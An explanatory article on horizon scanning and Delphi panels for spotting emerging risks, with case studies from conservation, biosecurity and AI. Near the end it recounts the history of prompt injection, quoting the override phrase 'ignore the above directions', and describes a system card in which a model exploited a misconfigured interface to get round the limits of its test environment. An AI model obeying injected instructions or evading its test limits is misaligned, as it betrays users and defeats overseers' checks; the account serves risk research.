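# Horizon scanning and Delphi panels for emerging AI risks

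## What horizon scanning and Delphi panels are

Horizon scanning is a systematic search for possible future threats and opportunities that are poorly recognised in a field. A Delphi panel is a group of experts who answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds and receive feedback on the group's answers between rounds. Governments, conservation scientists and biosecurity researchers have used both methods for years, and people who study artificial intelligence (AI) now use them to look for its risks and judge how serious they are.

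Organisers use scanning mainly to collect material and Delphi mainly to judge it. They often combine the two, because a scan tends to turn up more than anyone can act on, and the organisers then need a fair way to choose. Many scans therefore use Delphi's anonymous scoring and repeated rounds. A Delphi panel can also run without a scan, on questions the organisers wrote themselves.

The US National Academies' *Safeguarding the Bioeconomy* (2020) defines horizon scanning much as the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development does, as a technique for detecting early signs of potentially important developments. It also warns that some bodies use the term more broadly, for all structured thinking about the future, which others call foresight. The narrower sense is the useful one for detecting unrecognised risks, since the later stages of foresight work on material that somebody has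 already found.

Scanning can be routine work. British government guidance, as the committee describes it, suggests that each participant write up one find a week in no more than a page, explaining what the development is, why it caught the writer's attention, and how it might affect the office's policy.

The writer's finding is often a weak signal, an early and ambiguous piece of evidence that something important may be starting to change. *Unifying weak signals definitions to improve construct understanding* (van Veen and Ortt, 2021) gives the example of Steve Ballmer, then head of Microsoft, who saw a video of the first iPhone's launch in 2007. Ballmer misread the signal. He judged the phone too expensive and inconvenient to be a serious competitor, unaware of the new subscription model that would help it spread.

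van Veen and Ortt collected 68 descriptions of weak signals from the research literature, and the most popular of them turned up only five times. Their own proposal is to measure weakness as the distance between a signal and the perceiver's frame of reference. If that is right, the same news can be a weak signal to one person and a plain one to another; somebody who sold phone contracts for a living might have read the iPhone video correctly. It also means that "unrecognised" always needs a "by whom". A handful of specialists may know a risk well while the people who would have to deal with it have never heard of it.

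Scanners usually write up raw signals as issues before circulating them. Each issue is a short description of one possible development, which a group can then score and compare with others. One issue in the first annual conservation scan, *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2010* (Sutherland, Clout and colleagues, 2010), is a paragraph on microplastic pollution. It reports that world production of plastic resins had grown about 25-fold in forty years, that the waste breaks into tiny fragments which spread through sediments and soils, and that the effect on wildlife remained poorly understood.

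To see how a Delphi panel works, suppose eight colleagues must estimate how long an office move will take. In a meeting, the manager says three weeks and the others find reasons to agree. In a Delphi panel, each person writes down an estimate and a reason. A coordinator circulates the median, the spread and the reasons, without names, and everyone answers again. Someone who knows that the lift is broken can then change the group's estimate without openly contradicting the manager. *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) lists the method's defining features: nobody learns who gave which opinion, the organisers control the feedback, and a statistic represents the group's view.

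### Origins

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a Californian research organisation that at first worked mainly on defence, developed the Delphi method. They had to advise on matters for which no tested theory existed, and in the early 1950s they began to study how best to use groups of experts. The name refers to the Greek oracle, and the inventors disliked it because it suggested the occult. In *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, Dalkey and Helmer (1963) wrote that the method aimed to obtain the most reliable consensus of opinion from a group of experts.

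A few years later, Olaf Helmer, a logician by training, explained the case against ordinary meetings in *Analysis of the Future* (1967). He argued that a round table tends to end in a compromise shaped by the wrong things: the authority or loud voice of one member, people's reluctance to abandon an opinion they have stated in public, and the pull of the majority. With questionnaires, people don't have to give their opinions in front of the group.

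Helmer had already used the method to forecast the distant future with T. J. Gordon, a RAND consultant. For *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) approached about 150 people, of whom 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Just over half of the 82 were RAND staff or consultants. Six panels, each given four questionnaires, looked up to fifty years ahead at scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons.

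Machine intelligence was among Delphi's earliest subjects. The automation panel estimated when a machine would understand a standard IQ test and score above 150. According to Helmer, the panel's final median was 1990. Almost all of its members considered unemployment from automation a very serious problem, and a third expected social upheaval. RAND also published an early attack on the method, Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974), which concluded that conventional Delphi was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated.

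The idea of weak signals came from business strategy. In *Managing Strategic Surprise by Response to Weak Signals*, Ansoff (1975) pointed out that most of the firms caught by the oil crisis of the 1970s had modern forecasting and planning systems, although observers had blamed corporate surprises since the early 1950s on the lack of such systems. Ansoff and other strategists proposed that firms become more broadly aware of developments that were only starting, rather than try to better predict the ones already in view. Holopainen and Toivonen observe in *Weak signals* that the concept originally lacked an accurate definition, which helps explain how later writers came to produce 68 definitions.

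Horizon scanning came into use in medicine to keep pace with new technology, and in government to prepare policy. Britain built it into central policy-making through the Cabinet Office. Singapore, the Netherlands and Switzerland made similar efforts, with Singapore putting much of its effort into automating the search. Some countries had institutions for horizon scanning by the time *Models of Horizon Scanning* (Cuhls, Erdmann and colleagues, 2015) reviewed the field for the European Commission.

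The longest-running published series of horizon scans relevant to the method's track record began in September 2009, when a group of conservation scientists and policy specialists met in Cambridge and cut 61 submitted issues to 15. The group has repeated the exercise every year since. For the seventeenth scan, *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026* (Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues, 2026), a panel of 26 scored 96 issues, discussed 35 and published 15. The scan includes AI as an opportunity, because low-power optical chips and very small machine-learning models could change how people monitor wildlife.

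### Looking for new issues and following known ones

Horizon scanning can be exploratory or issue-centred. In exploratory scanning, scanners search widely, with no particular issue in mind, for the first signs of change, such as an early scientific paper on a new technology. In issue-centred scanning, they start with an already documented issue and gather further signals that confirm or undercut the idea that it is emerging.

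Biofuels show why the difference matters. Many people, including some conservationists, at first praised the fuels' environmental benefits, and the field failed to foresee how widely biofuels would spread or what growing them would do to the land. Sutherland, Clout and colleagues thought scanning might have picked up the development of the technology decades earlier, the first commercial crops, and the recent advocacy for the fuels. Detecting the technology early would have required exploratory scanning. Once biofuels were on somebody's list, issue-centred scanning could have picked up the crops and the advocacy with less effort, because the scanners would have known which words to search for.

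The same division of labour applies to AI. A team that tracks AI-assisted cyberattacks every week may become very good at it and still learn nothing about a danger that nobody has identified yet.

### Lists, rankings, probabilities and scenarios

Readers of these exercises often confuse lists of issues, rankings, probabilities and scenarios. Including microplastic pollution in a list of issues means only that it deserves attention. A ranking places it above or below other issues, such as invasive lionfish. A probability is a number for how likely an event is, and somebody can later check whether the event happened. For example, a panel might give a 60 percent chance that most fish from a named fishery will contain plastic by a given year. A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future, such as a coast in 2040 where nobody will buy the shellfish. A fisheries ministry could use it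 to test a plan without believing that it will come true.

The conservation scan for 2010 produced a list of 15 issues, which its organisers deliberately left unranked. They wrote that their aim was "not to predict the future" but to identify issues in time for research and policy. Participants did score issues during the process, but they judged whether an issue was poorly known and potentially important, not how likely it was, so an issue that came to nothing is not a failed forecast.

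In Gordon and Helmer's summary of their panel on war, the median answers were a 10 percent chance of another major war within ten years and a 25 percent chance within twenty-five. Such forecasts can be checked, but a single event is weak evidence of whether a percentage was right. A better test is whether the panel is calibrated over many forecasts, so that events it gave a 10 percent chance happen about one time in ten.

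The same questionnaire can produce rankings and probabilities that compare risks differently. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report a three-round Delphi panel, run in late 2025, in which 272 experts judged 24 AI risks. AI systems with dangerous capabilities and competitive racing among developers or states had the same average severity, 3.49 out of 5. But the panel put the chance of catastrophic harm (for example, more than a million deaths) within five years at 21.5 percent for dangerous capabilities and 16.6 percent for racing, if organisations and governments carry on as they are. The margins of error overlap, so the gap may be noise, but the severity ranking alone would not show it. Saeri and colleagues caution that their percentages summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies.

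Scenarios usually come later in the process and draw on the other products. In a foresight model that researchers at ETH Zurich developed for Swiss policy-making, scanning comes first, then an assessment of the policy problems, then scenario writing. Scenarios in the same set can contradict each other without anyone having made a mistake, because they are used to find plans that would work in more than one of them.

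### Open lists and closed lists

Participants in an open-list exercise suggest risks themselves, while those in a closed-list exercise rate risks that the organisers fixed in advance. Either kind may be called a Delphi.

For Gordon and Helmer's panel on scientific breakthroughs, the organisers first asked members to name inventions and discoveries that were both urgently needed and feasible within fifty years. They condensed the replies into 49 items, which they used in later questionnaires. After the second round, they found reasonable agreement on ten items and chose, at their own discretion, 17 of the other 39 to pursue. The organisers therefore had a large say in which of the members' ideas were considered further.

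The AI panel of 2025 worked from a closed list of 24 risks. The list came from an earlier review, in which Peter Slattery and colleagues examined 74 existing frameworks and found that most of the 1,725 risks in them fitted into 24 groups. Because every expert judges the same items on the same scale, a large panel can produce comparisons that free-form suggestions could not support. But the list can include only risks that earlier writers had documented. An expert who has noticed something new may mention it in a comment or count it under a broad category without saying so, but the scores will not show it.

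A fixed scale can narrow the answers further. The 24 risks included harm to the welfare of AI systems, but the ten areas of harm on the severity scale did not include harm to AI systems. Several experts said their ratings reflected uncertainty about the framing more than a view of the risk.

Only an open-list exercise, then, can bring up a risk that isn't already on the list, though it may still miss one. Participants can submit only what they have noticed, and conservation scanners have found that groups looking for novel issues drift towards important, familiar ones. Gordon and Helmer wrote that their own study, which had an open first round, "cannot hope to uncover the unexpected" and had to concentrate on developments that one could extrapolate from the present, although some of the answers surprised them.

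For AI, the main questions are how these methods bring out risks that nobody has yet recognised, and what their record on earlier technologies implies about using them for this one. People disagree about what should count as a record. Specialists who advised the National Academies' committee rejected the hit rate as a measure of scanning, because an early warning may prompt action that prevents the harm. They preferred to ask whether a scan had led policy-makers to consider more issues or more options. This test is fair to warnings that worked, but any long enough list of worries would pass it, so somebody still has to count the misses and false alarms.

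## How scanners find weak signals

A scan can miss a risk before scoring begins, either because the organisers' question leaves it out or because nobody on the team looks where its first sign appears.

### The guiding question

The National Academies committee recommended deciding at the start whether the scan will feed scenarios or identify specific issues for policy, how broad it will be, whether it will draw on machine-readable sources or expert opinion, and how far ahead it will look. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Horizon Scanning for Infectious Diseases* (Miles, Wakimoto and colleagues, 2025) argues that people have to make these decisions themselves, because they depend on an organisation's goals and on whose interests count.

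It is hard to judge in advance how broad a scan should be. A US Forest Service team tried scanning for issues in "natural resources and the environment", found the topic too broad, and settled on forests. A narrower question saves work but can exclude relevant signals. In a scan for infectious diseases, the obvious signals are sick animals and odd clusters of patients. Miles and colleagues would also watch long-distance travel, stocks of protective equipment and distrust of vaccination, since these affect how far an outbreak spreads. A team that asked only which germ might come next would have no reason to report them.

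How organisers define a new issue also affects what scanners find. In *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa* (Seymour, Tolley and colleagues, 2026), 14 professionals looked for issues that were either entirely new or about to intensify sharply. Fracking, the extraction of gas by fracturing rock, qualified only under the second criterion. South Africa had dropped the idea of fracking in the dry Karoo region because the gas reserves turned out smaller than expected and water was too scarce, but methods that use foam instead of water have since revived interest.

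Scanners also need to know which issues their client is already aware of. In *Monitoring Emerging Issues*, Hines, Baldwin and colleagues (2021) describe a scanning system for the Forest Service that relied largely on volunteers. They warn that without a list of current issues, scanners from outside the organisation may struggle to tell an emerging issue from one its managers have discussed for years.

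The time horizon largely determines which documents are worth reading. *Horizon Scans can be accelerated using novel information retrieval* (Schmidt, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works at the NIHR Innovation Observatory, a British centre that looks for new medical technology. Evidence of an early idea often comes from patents, press releases and funding calls. By the time a product is close to approval, there are published studies and regulators' documents. Scanners who read only peer-reviewed papers are therefore working with a fairly short horizon, whatever their stated aim. *Reporting Horizon Scanning Studies*, a 2026 proposal for health scans, recommends that scanners state their horizon because it influences which signals they find.

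In AI, a team that asks what new models might be able to do will collect different signals than one that asks what people are connecting models to. Prompt injection, discussed below, came to matter mostly because people connected models to other systems.

### The scanners

The South African organisers chose people who were active in conservation, dealt with policy and could reach different professional networks. The group's expertise ranged from reptiles, insects and fresh water to environmental law and medicine. Eleven of the 14 held academic posts, some alongside another job, so the scan probably drew more on universities than on business.

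Specialists who advised the National Academies' committee supported mixing fields because a person's expertise falls off steeply outside the narrow area of their training or experience. They saw particular value in generalists, and said that neither age nor a long publication list explains who predicts well. People from different backgrounds are also less likely to share preconceptions, so as a group they are less likely to look only for evidence that fits them.

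Much of that evidence concerns judging and predicting, which matter more once a group starts scoring issues. A varied group helps with collecting issues for a simpler reason, because a lawyer and an entomologist come across different things. Organisers can't easily test whether candidates think differently from one another, but they can recruit across countries and occupations instead. An open call on the internet can also bring in people the organisers would never have thought to invite.

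### Searching by hand and by machine

The scanners in Seymour and colleagues' study searched for about four months. They talked to colleagues, followed the news and industry reports, read policy documents and scientific papers, and watched developments in their own fields. Each then submitted three or four issues, 51 in all.

Searching this way can turn up unpublished results, conference remarks, and developments that don't have a settled name yet. But it takes a lot of labour, and the scanners' habits shape what they find. A specialist in invasive plants, for example, will tend to notice developments in that field. Other people also can't easily repeat the search and see what it skipped.

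Software can cover far more text. Many health agencies use Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), a system that the World Health Organization (WHO) and the European Commission developed to gather material from news reports, official websites and other public sources. *Event-based surveillance in Republic of Korea* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes how eight staff at the Korean disease agency used it between June and October 2023. The system supplied 99,945 items, and the staff judged 2,844 of them worth checking. After checking, they recorded 425 events that might threaten the country. They detected eight events an average of about 20 days before WHO posted them on its outbreak pages, and learned of seven others from WHO.

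Twenty days is a useful head start, but these were mostly diseases already well known in the field. Dengue alone accounted for more than a quarter of the 425 events. The Korean figures show that a large automated search can give earlier notice of familiar threats, which is closer to issue-centred than to exploratory scanning.

More sources do not necessarily help much. Staff at the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health institute, normally used EIOS to read 56 chosen sources. *Design and implementation of an evaluation framework* (Martín-Sánchez, Esquevin and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week test in July 2023 in which an evaluator screened a second feed of more than 1,000 sources alongside the usual 56.

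| | Usual feed | Wider feed |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | 56 | More than 1,000 |
| Articles to screen | 1,138 | 35,546 |
| Signals captured on the day, out of 20 | 15 | 16 |
| Signals per 1,000 articles | 13.2 | 0.5 |

The wider feed caught one more signal and typically picked signals up half a day sooner, but it required about 31 times as much reading. The other four signals weren't in EIOS and came from restricted official channels, such as the European Union's early-warning system and the team's own mailbox.

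The 20 signals were the ones the institute's team reported, so a threat the whole team overlooked would not lower either score. The test also favoured the short list, because experienced staff had picked its sources for the kind of threat they usually handled. A team looking for something unfamiliar might do better with a wider range of sources. Even a good list goes out of date, and by December only 35 of the 56 sources were still active.

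Automated search is also poorly suited to finding developments that nobody has named, however much text it covers. Most systems retrieve documents by keywords that someone has to supply. Scanners can easily search for "dengue", but for an unnamed development they have to use general words and then read through a lot of irrelevant material.

### The oyster herpes case

The International Biosecurity Intelligence System, which has informed Australian government decisions since 2006, collects news, research, blogs and social media posts to watch for pests and diseases of animals, plants and marine life. Some of its searches use broad terms such as "outbreak" or "dead", and others name a particular disease, such as oyster herpes virus.

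People do much of the filtering. Registered users, approved by an administrator, move articles that look important onto the home page and demote irrelevant ones. The system keeps the rejected articles so its software can learn from them. A wider group of subscribers gets a daily email listing what the registered users have flagged.

In one case the system picked up a report of oyster herpes virus at a farm in the United Kingdom that had bought used equipment from a French oyster farm struck by the disease. Further intelligence from the system showed that businesses closed by the disease were selling off their equipment, some of it to other countries. In response, the Australian government changed its biosecurity policy to require that all used aquaculture equipment be decontaminated on arrival.

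The virus was already known, and software could search for its name. The route, second-hand equipment, was new, and people had to look beyond one farm's purchase to notice it. Nobody knows whether contaminated equipment would otherwise have reached Australia, but the signal led to a specific and fairly cheap precaution, and most scans can't show that much.

### Scanning with language models

Language models can search by meaning as well as by keyword. In the 2025 and 2026 studies, they were fairly good at finding documents that matched a clear description, but much worse at naming early signals on their own.

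In *Artificial Intelligence for Evidence Synthesis of Emerging Biologics to Improve Skeletal Health*, a July 2026 review of treatments for brittle bone disease, GPT-4o found all 13 studies that human reviewers kept in the end. It also let 96 extra studies through the first round, where the reviewers had told it to keep anything doubtful. Results were weaker in *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026), where an AI system flagged papers that described disease outbreaks. For Lassa fever, it found 82 percent of the relevant papers, and 69 percent of the papers it flagged were relevant. For Zika, the figures were 71 and 58 percent.

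*EpiGIS pro*, a 2026 paper describing a disease-surveillance platform, reports that a language model turned news articles into structured records of disease events with a success rate of 92.4 percent. That rate covers only the articles the model received, so a scanner would also want to know how many outbreaks never reached the platform.

Schmidt and colleagues tested software on material much closer to a horizon scan, including news, funding calls and trial registries. Their tool compares unread documents with those an analyst has marked as relevant and ranks similar ones first. The researchers replayed 12 past scans and four sets of papers from systematic reviews. In theory, the version with a language model cut the reading by about 65 percent while finding 95 percent of the relevant items. In a live scan, however, nobody knows when the 95 percent mark has passed. The reduction fell to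 20 percent when the researchers used a statistical rule to decide when it was safe to stop.

The hardest usable material was a set of news articles on quantum technology in health care, many of them about distant and speculative uses. The basic tool saved almost no work on that set. Adding a language model's yes-or-no judgements raised the saving to 29 percent, and leaving out the vague, distant items raised it to 50 percent. Those items, which most resemble weak signals, caused most of the errors. The test also used one analyst's past choices as the right answers, so it shows how quickly software can find what that analyst picked, but not whether it would have found anything the analyst missed.

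*BackTrend* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI systems could name early signals themselves. The study started with 25 AI topics that were well established by 2024, such as large language models, and worked backwards through the research literature to find their early signals. To qualify, a research direction had to start out rare, grow before the end of 2023, and grow again in 2024. Two researchers checked the candidates and kept 66. Seven AI systems then had to name each topic's early signals using only evidence from before 2024.

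The best system, DeepSeek-R1, scored 10.1 percent on a measure that combines the share of its answers that were right with the share of known signals it found. Its ten most confident answers for each question covered 18.5 percent of the known signals on average. The systems often named something close to a known signal, or something too general. More searching helped one research agent only up to a point, and it did better with eight rounds of web search than with no limit.

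These scores may understate the systems' ability. When two people reviewed 100 of the unmatched answers without seeing the official list, one judged 57 percent plausible and the other 49 percent. The systems tested, including GPT-5.4, also trail the best models available at the end of 2026. But the task was easier than real scanning. The systems had information on which topics had become important, and some had been trained on text written after 2023, so part of their answers may have come from that text.

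A model can also produce a reasonable list of signals without searching for any. In April 2024, Miles and colleagues asked Microsoft's Copilot chatbot for types of weak signal that could warn of a disease outbreak. It listed general categories, such as social media trends and unusual animal behaviour. When they asked instead for signals that a disease would spread beyond the first outbreak, it gave nearly the same answer.

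Prompting models to think through consequences may be more productive. In *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents repeatedly ask what would happen next if a given AI product came into use. The four products included a companion chatbot and a "griefbot" that imitates someone who has died. The agents produced 27 to 47 distinct risks per product. The researchers gave 42 experts and 42 laypeople a similar exercise. The experts named fewer risks than the agents, and generally ones with less reach across society, though raters judged them more likely. The laypeople raised more emotionally charged concerns. The agents were useful for breadth, but they only suggested what could happen and gave no evidence that any of it had begun. A scanner could use such a list to decide where to look.

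### From signals to issues

Scanners with hundreds of finds need to keep track of them. *Integrating horizon scanning and strategic risk prioritisation* (Garnett, Lickorish and colleagues, 2016) describes a three-year programme for a partnership led by the British environment department. At a workshop, policy staff first agreed on the main factors that mattered to them, such as food production. Researchers then filed each find under a factor. Food finds included a chip that texts people about rotting food and a farm in a wartime air-raid shelter under London.

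Garnett and colleagues recorded each find's title, source, date and type of evidence, and added a short explanation or critique. For the discovery of H1N1 influenza in marine mammals, for instance, they logged an online news item and a journal article. They deliberately did not judge the sources at this stage. They point out that the first information about an emerging issue often comes from fringe sources, and that testing credibility early would discard much of it. Later the team compared the finds with other literature, consulted experts, and grouped related finds. If experts could not draw a conclusion about an issue, the team returned it to the database for future scans.

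When scanners sort their finds under agreed factors, they can easily lose one that fits none of them, and it may be the most original. The groups can also be too broad. Readers will think they already know about "more hydropower", whereas a panel can examine how dams break up rivers in the Andean Amazon. An AI scan that filed every odd finding under "misuse" would have the same problem. The written issues form the long list, which the group then scores.

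### Signals about AI

Incident databases are a natural starting point for scanning AI risks, but they mainly record harm already done. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses software to collect cases from news reports for its incident monitor. It counts an event as an incident if an AI system's development, use or malfunction led to harm, and as a hazard if it could plausibly have led to harm. Hazards give some earlier warning, but only after a journalist has written about them. The separate AI Incident Database relies on people to submit reports and editors to review them. Both databases are good for seeing whether a known problem is spreading, but less useful for finding one that hasn't hurt or alarmed anyone.

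Research papers can show a weakness earlier, sometimes while it exists only in a laboratory. But most weaknesses that researchers demonstrate in AI models will never matter much outside the experiment, and scanners can rarely tell from a paper's title which ones will.

System cards, which AI companies publish to describe their testing of new models, can also contain early signs. OpenAI's system card for its o1 model, from September 2024, describes a hacking exercise in which the target computer failed to start. The model looked around the test network, found a badly configured control interface, and used it to launch a new copy of the target with a command that revealed the answer. Nobody was harmed, so an incident database would have had little to record, but a scanner who read the card closely could have written an issue about models that work around the limits of their test environment.

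Outside evaluators, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the American non-profit METR, publish similar findings and sometimes test models before release. Their reports are more independent than a company's own. But evaluators usually design tests around dangers already named, so much of their work is issue-centred. A scanner may learn more from odd behaviour mentioned in a side note than from the main score.

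All of this is information that companies and evaluators choose to publish, or that leaks out. Outsiders generally can't see how unreleased models behave, what users' logs contain, which tests a company ran but left out of the system card, or which near misses its staff fixed quietly. At the Robert Koch Institute, four of the 20 signals came through restricted channels to which the German officers had access. People who scan for AI risks from outside usually have no comparable access, and they can't work out what share of the signals they are missing. Recruiting company staff as scanners would help only as far as their employers allowed them to talk.

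### Prompt injection, 2022 to 2023

Prompt injection is an attack in which text overrides a language model's instructions. In 2022, developers were building products on OpenAI's GPT-3 by writing an instruction, such as "translate this into French", and adding whatever the user typed. The model received both as one piece of text, with no firm boundary between them. If the user typed "ignore the above directions" and asked for something else, the model might do that instead.

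The security company Preamble reported the weakness privately to OpenAI in May 2022. In September the data scientist Riley Goodside demonstrated it on Twitter. The programmer Simon Willison named it on 12 September in a blog post, *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. Within days Twitter users were giving instructions to a bot that promoted remote work, and they got it to take responsibility for the Challenger space shuttle disaster.

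Perez and Ribeiro studied prompt injection systematically in *Ignore Previous Prompt*, a workshop paper of November 2022. In February 2023, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues described a more serious version in *Not What You've Signed Up For*, in which an attacker can hide instructions in a web page or an email that the model will read later while working for somebody else. In August 2023 OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software weaknesses, put prompt injection first in its top ten for language-model applications. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned organisations about it the same month.

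Hines and colleagues expect an issue to begin with rare mentions in fringe sources, then appear more often and in more credible ones, and finally reach decision-makers' agendas. Prompt injection did this in about eleven months. How early a scanner could have caught it depends on where the scanner was looking:

- **May 2022:** only somebody with access to Preamble or OpenAI could have known about the report.
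- **September 2022:** a person who followed programmers on social media could have seen it. A keyword search for "prompt injection" would have found nothing before Willison's post, although a broader search for GPT-3 and "exploit" might have worked.
- **November 2022:** a scan of research papers could have picked it up.
- **February 2023:** the danger to people who had done nothing unusual was now in print, and a panel would have had good reason to score the issue highly.
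- **August 2023:** security bodies already had it on their lists, so it was no longer a discovery.

The OECD's monitor opened only in November 2023, too late to help. It might not have helped even if it had opened earlier, because the early cases were mostly pranks.

A well-chosen panel might have done better than any of these searches. Web developers had known since the late 1990s about SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into an ordinary form and the website runs it. Willison compared prompt injection to it in his post. The strongest case for having a web security specialist on an AI panel in early 2022 is that someone who knew this history and had seen how developers put GPT-3 prompts together could have worked out the problem before anyone reported it.

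This signal looks easier to spot in hindsight. People were posting many tricks with GPT-3 that September, and most came to nothing. A scanner would have had to pick this one out and then explain to a panel why a prank on a remote-work bot belonged on the long list.

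## How a long list of issues becomes a short one

Horizon scans leave out most of the issues people submit. The annual conservation scan publishes fewer than one in five. Organisers cut so many because a busy official may read 15 half-page summaries but won't read 80. In the process, it is easy to lose a strange issue with little evidence behind it.

### The annual conservation scan

In a typical year, about 25 experts each submit two to five issues. They score the whole list anonymously for novelty, plausibility and impact, research the highest-scoring issues, discuss them at a workshop, and score them again. *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2014* (Sutherland, Aveling and colleagues, 2014) gives the numbers at each stage.

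That year's panel had 20 members, some of them professional horizon scanners. Members consulted other people before submitting issues, and at least 369 people contributed ideas, about 150 of them through the expert commissions of the International Union for Conservation of Nature. This produced 81 issues, each described in about 200 words.

Every member scored the issues privately from 1 to 1,000. A score near 1,000 meant an issue was little known and likely to have substantial environmental effects. A score near 1 could mean that it was well known, or that it was little known but unlikely to matter. The organisers converted each person's scores into ranks, so that generous and harsh scorers counted equally, and averaged the ranks for each issue.

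The 35 issues with the best averages advanced to the next stage. The organisers added four that members thought deserved another look and four that they had accidentally left out of the first scoring. For each of these 43 issues, two people who had not suggested it checked the technical details and judged how likely the issue was to become prominent.

In September 2013 the panel met in Cambridge and discussed the issues one at a time. The person who had suggested an issue could not be among the first three to speak about it. After each discussion, the members privately scored the issue again. The 15 issues with the best average ranks made the published list, which included a carbon-based solar cell and the sinking of drained peatland in Southeast Asia.

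Sutherland and colleagues still used this procedure for the 2026 scan, with some fixes. Scorers tire as they work down a long list, so the organisers gave each scorer the issues in one of three orders, chosen at random. They rejected six submissions about recent funding cuts because the cuts were already happening and widely discussed. After the first scoring, they removed one issue that raised ethical concerns and one that an earlier scan had covered, and replaced them with the next two in the ranking. They also found that submitters had prepared two issues with generative AI. The panel examined both more sceptically than the rest, and neither reached the final 15.

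The process costs very little. After ten years of scans, Sutherland and Ockendon put the annual budget at £9,000 in *Conservation issues on the horizon*, and said they often spent less. They also said they had struggled to find people who understood the wide range of new technologies well, a gap that would matter more in a scan about AI.

### The bioengineering scans

Researchers in Cambridge adapted the method to biological engineering, the use of engineering techniques on living systems. For *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* (Wintle, Boehm and colleagues, 2017), 27 participants from the UK and the US submitted issues. Merging duplicates left 70, which the participants cut to 34 and then 20.

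A broad topic such as "regulation of bioengineering" tends to outscore the narrower issues it contains, although no official could act on it. To guide how broadly people framed their issues, the organisers circulated one example written at five levels of detail. Level 1, research that people could use for either good or harm, was too broad. Level 3, the changing regulation of risky virus experiments, illustrated by an American moratorium, was about right. Level 5, a single symposium about such experiments, was too narrow.

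Before the organisers settled the shortlist, participants could save issues that were about to drop out. They saved two, and a third came back later. In the final top 20, one issue turned out to be an example of another, so the two were merged and the 21st moved up. The group then voted to replace brain–machine interfaces, which it considered outside biological engineering, with a slightly lower-ranked issue.

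The panel deliberately left out some very serious risks. Bioengineers had already widely discussed one of them, the extreme harm that a small, malicious group might do with better access to resources. The panel also left out developments that seemed too improbable or too distant, such as xenobiology, the attempt to build life on a different chemistry. Wintle and colleagues stress that the omitted issues were not necessarily less important, and suggest a separate exercise for the improbable ones.

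Kemp, Adam and colleagues (2020), in *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, repeated the exercise with 38 participants, half of them new, from 13 countries. They followed the IDEA protocol, a method related to Delphi in which people investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. The panel submitted 83 issues, shortlisted 41 and published 20. Only 25 people could attend the workshop, and the participants from Peru, Zambia and Malaysia were not among them.

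| Scan | Participants | Issues submitted | Shortlist | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservation, 2014 | 20 | 81 | 43 | 15 |
| Bioengineering, 2017 | 27 | 70 | 34 | 20 |
| Bioengineering, 2020 | 38, then 25 | 83 | 41 | 20 |
| Conservation, 2026 | 26 | 96 | 35 | 15 |

In 2020 the organisers also appointed devil's advocates, without telling the rest of the group who they were. Two people were allowed to propose more speculative issues at the start, and two others argued against the prevailing view at the workshop. The first pair proposed nine issues, of which six reached the shortlist. Four of the nine (44 percent) made the final list, compared with roughly 22 percent of everybody else's issues. Nine issues are too few to rule out luck, but this is some evidence that a panel will accept speculative issues when somebody has the job of proposing them.

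### AI in the biosecurity scans

Two of the 20 issues in 2020 relied directly on AI. One was the design of proteins for a chosen function. Biologists had found this laborious, and one family of cancer treatments that combines working parts of several proteins had taken decades to reach patients. Machine learning was getting much better at predicting a protein's structure from its amino acid sequence, and the panel thought it might make protein design much easier. The panel listed the issue among those most relevant within five years.

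The panel expected this to lead to new industrial catalysts and medicines. It also saw that somebody could design agents more lethal than existing ones, or more selective in whom they harm, and that toxins people now get from natural sources might become easier to make.

The other issue was the convergence of human genomics with computing, which the panel placed five to ten years away. Companies were using machine learning to analyse genetic data and search for drugs, and the panel's concerns were mostly ethical. A third issue, laboratories that run experiments for remote customers, depended more on robots than on AI. The risk was that a laboratory might run an experiment without asking what it was for. The 2017 list had already combined AI and robotics in an issue about software that designs and analyses experiments while technicians or robots do the bench work.

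Bioengineers put all of these on the list. A panel of only AI researchers might have missed the protein issue, because seeing the danger in it takes some knowledge of toxins. Kemp and colleagues suggest that future scans examine bioengineering together with overlapping fields such as AI.

WHO has since run scans of its own. Luke Kemp, lead author on the 2020 scan, prepared the first, *Emerging technologies and dual-use concerns*, which WHO published in 2021. According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, experts from a range of disciplines looked two decades ahead for scientific developments that people might misuse, and identified 15 priorities. The research that worried WHO included the laboratory synthesis of poliovirus and horsepox virus.

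WHO also looked for developments that could improve health. For its *Emerging trends and technologies* (Kemp, Ilchmann and colleagues, 2022), a global expert group identified and scored topics and again chose 15, with the same twenty-year horizon.

Tucker's *WHO and artificial intelligence* analyses all eight foresight documents that WHO published between 2021 and 2024. Superintelligent or existentially dangerous AI was rarely mentioned, and only in introductory passages. The main text dealt with particular uses of AI in health care and with problems such as poor data and bias. Tucker argues that WHO's framing, choice of experts and design of the exercises steered the results towards its existing policy. A simpler reason may be part of the explanation: experts consulted by a health agency will mostly talk about health. Either way, a risk's absence from these lists doesn't show that anyone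 considered it and judged it minor.

### Why non-specialists check the issues

In the bioengineering scans, the people who researched a shortlisted issue had not proposed it and, at least in 2017, were generally not experts in it. The 2020 organisers called these researchers "cynics" and assigned at least two to each issue.

Outsiders research each issue because an expert already has settled opinions about what is feasible and whose work is good, and will share them at the workshop anyway. An outsider who does the reading becomes another informed person on the panel. With two cynics and the proposer, at least three people know the subject in some depth, so the others don't have to rely on one enthusiast's account.

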